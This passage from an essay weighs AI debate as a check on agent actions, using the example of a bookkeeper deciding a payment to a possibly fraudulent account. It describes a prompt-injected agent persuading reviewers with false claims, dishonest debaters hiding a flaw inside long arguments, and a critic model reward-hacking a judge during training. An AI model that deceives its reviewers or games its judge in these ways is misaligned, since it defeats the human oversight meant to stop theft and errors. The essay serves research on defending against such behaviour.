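| Does the firm owe the money? | Yes. *Purchase order:* paper for 480.00 euros, delivered 24 February. | Agrees. |
| Does account 9042 belong to Brandt Paper? | Yes. *Email of 3 March, unverified:* "Our new account ends in 9042." | Nothing shows this. *Payment history:* 14 payments to Brandt Paper, all to the account ending 3187. *Mail log:* the sender first wrote to the firm on 3 March. |
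| Has anyone confirmed the change? | The email is confirmation enough. | No. *Call log:* no call to Brandt Paper since 3 March. |

In both arguments, the firm owes 480 euros. They differ only on who owns the account, and the record doesn't show who does. The bookkeeper therefore doesn't need to decide who argued better, and refuses the payment until Brandt Paper confirms the new account by phone, on a number the firm already had.

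An approval card built from the tool call would already have marked 9042 as a new recipient. The challenger adds the mail log entry and answers the agent's story about the change of bank, which might otherwise have led the reviewer to dismiss the warning.

The copied values are essential. Without them, the agent could write that a colleague had phoned Brandt Paper on Monday, the challenger could deny it, and the bookkeeper would have only the two models' conflicting claims to judge by.

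They also have a limit that the story experiments didn't test. The story determined the right answer in those experiments, so every genuine quotation was reliable evidence. A firm's records can contain an email from a thief, so the table labels the email as unverified.

### Arguments too long to check

The invoice debate is short because one fact settles the dispute. Suppose the agent instead wants to run a 4,000-line script that reorganises the supplier database. It could split its case into hundreds of small, plausible claims, one of which is false. The challenger might be confident that the script is dangerous but unable to find the false claim. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

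Most of the replies are mathematical. The original theory assumed that an honest debater could do an enormous amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the honest side needs only a feasible amount, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a debate in which the challenger no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits its case into claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a probability that it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. An honest estimator can defeat any wrong argument from a dishonest prover. But the method is useful for establishing correct answers only if the problem is stable, meaning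 roughly that small errors in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler procedure with a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems.

These proofs don't show that a bookkeeper could follow the exchange. For approvals, a firm could more simply refuse any action whose justification is too long to check, and have the agent divide the work into smaller steps that the firm can undo. Judges' confidence can also help. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges were at least 75% confident in about 65% of debates, and they were right in 94% of those. A firm could let a reviewer approve only when confident and send the rest to someone with more expertise, though this would delay many legitimate actions.

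### When the wrong side is more persuasive

A hijacked agent might argue better than the challenger, but Khan and colleagues found some reason for optimism. As they selected for more persuasive arguments, model judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Persuasive skill helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one, perhaps because the honest one had better quotations to choose from.

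In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed that style can influence people even when the evidence stays the same. Each of 369 participants read a debate about which of two suspects in a detective story was guilty. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to include technical jargon, faulty logic, extra length or a strong first impression. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one model, so the effect may be smaller for rewrites that haven't been selected this way.

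Uncertain reviewers, such as a bookkeeper asked about an unfamiliar account, may be the easiest to mislead. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, in conversations with a single model, true and false arguments were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their initial answer. False arguments did relatively worse with people who were already confident of the truth.

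The best available protection is probably to put the recorded values above the arguments and keep the arguments short. Style will still have some effect, as it did in the detective stories, where the debaters were also supposed to stick to the facts. But a reviewer who has already seen 14 payments to account 3187 can check a persuasive paragraph against them.

### Two copies with one blind spot

A challenger that is a copy of the agent may share the agent's mistake. It will then argue for refusal on weaker grounds, which the reviewer may reasonably dismiss. Debate between copies of a single model still helped human judges in studies by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues. A model instructed to find faults may notice one that it missed when its task was to finish the job, but it can't report a fault it is unable to recognise.

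*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested panels of model judges and found error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 among copies of the same model. Using a different model may help, but less than one might hope, because models from different companies also make correlated errors.

Giving the challenger different information may help more. In the invoice debate, the challenger succeeds because it searches the payment history and the mail log, which the agent had no reason to consult. It could do this without reading the invoice or the email, so instructions hidden in them couldn't hijack both debaters.

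### A challenger that objects to everything

A challenger that must always argue for refusal will object even when the agent pays the right account. Every prompt then includes an objection, so the bookkeeper can't tell from its presence alone whether a payment is wrong. The bookkeeper may start to ignore objections or refuse many harmless payments.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the model acting as judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words solved this. With the limit, debate kept the judge reliable during training, whereas a model trained without a critic learned to make the judge accept wrong answers. But the limit stopped critics from explaining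 some points properly.

Letting the challenger agree is better than making it object briefly, because an objection is informative when it doesn't always appear. Irving and colleagues allowed both debaters to support the same answer, and the critics in the trial by Elasky and colleagues could endorse a solution.

Even accurate objections can distract a reviewer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers worked with model-written code reviews. They found more minor problems than before but no more serious ones, and saved no time. A challenger that gives equal emphasis to a misspelt reference and a wrong account number could distract the bookkeeper in the same way.

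### Time, and the actions that could justify it

Each judgement in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes. At that rate, a reviewer would need more than seven hours to judge 40 requests, compared with about 22 minutes using the ledger of Hossain and colleagues.

A shorter debate may work nearly as well. Elasky and colleagues got almost all the benefit from a single critique, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference between one round and three. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were no more accurate when they could ask the debaters questions. A 100-word challenge next to the approval card would take perhaps half a minute to read. But the evidence for stopping after one round comes from model judges. In a quarter of the debates that human judges got wrong in the study by Michael and colleagues, the judges had stopped after the first round, before either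 side could answer the other's claims.

Even a full debate is worth its cost only if the stakes are high enough. Suppose the bookkeeper's time costs 40 euros an hour, so 11 minutes cost 7.33 euros, and that one payment in fifty would go to a thief without a debate. For payments of 480 euros, the average loss is 9.60 euros per payment, and debates would have to prevent 76% of the thefts to cover the bookkeeper's time. For payments of 48,000 euros, they would have to prevent only 0.8%. Both percentages would be higher if the calculation included the cost of running the models and of delaying honest payments.

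Full debates therefore make sense for rare, irreversible actions that could cause a large loss, such as sending a large sum to a supplier's new account, deleting a database that has no backup, or replacing the program that controls a cryptocurrency wallet. At Bybit, a challenger could have helped only by examining the transaction that reached the signing devices, because the web page would have misled it along with the signers.

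The dispute should also be one that argument can clarify. If one value decides the matter, the reviewer needs only that value. *SafeHarness* (2026) limits its automatic checks in a similar way. Fixed rules approve low-risk tool calls and block the most dangerous ones, a model judges the calls in between, and only cases that remain ambiguous get a deeper analysis of whether the user or an attacker caused the action. A firm could reserve debates for these few ambiguous cases, and show the bookkeeper the arguments only when the challenger has found a reason to refuse.
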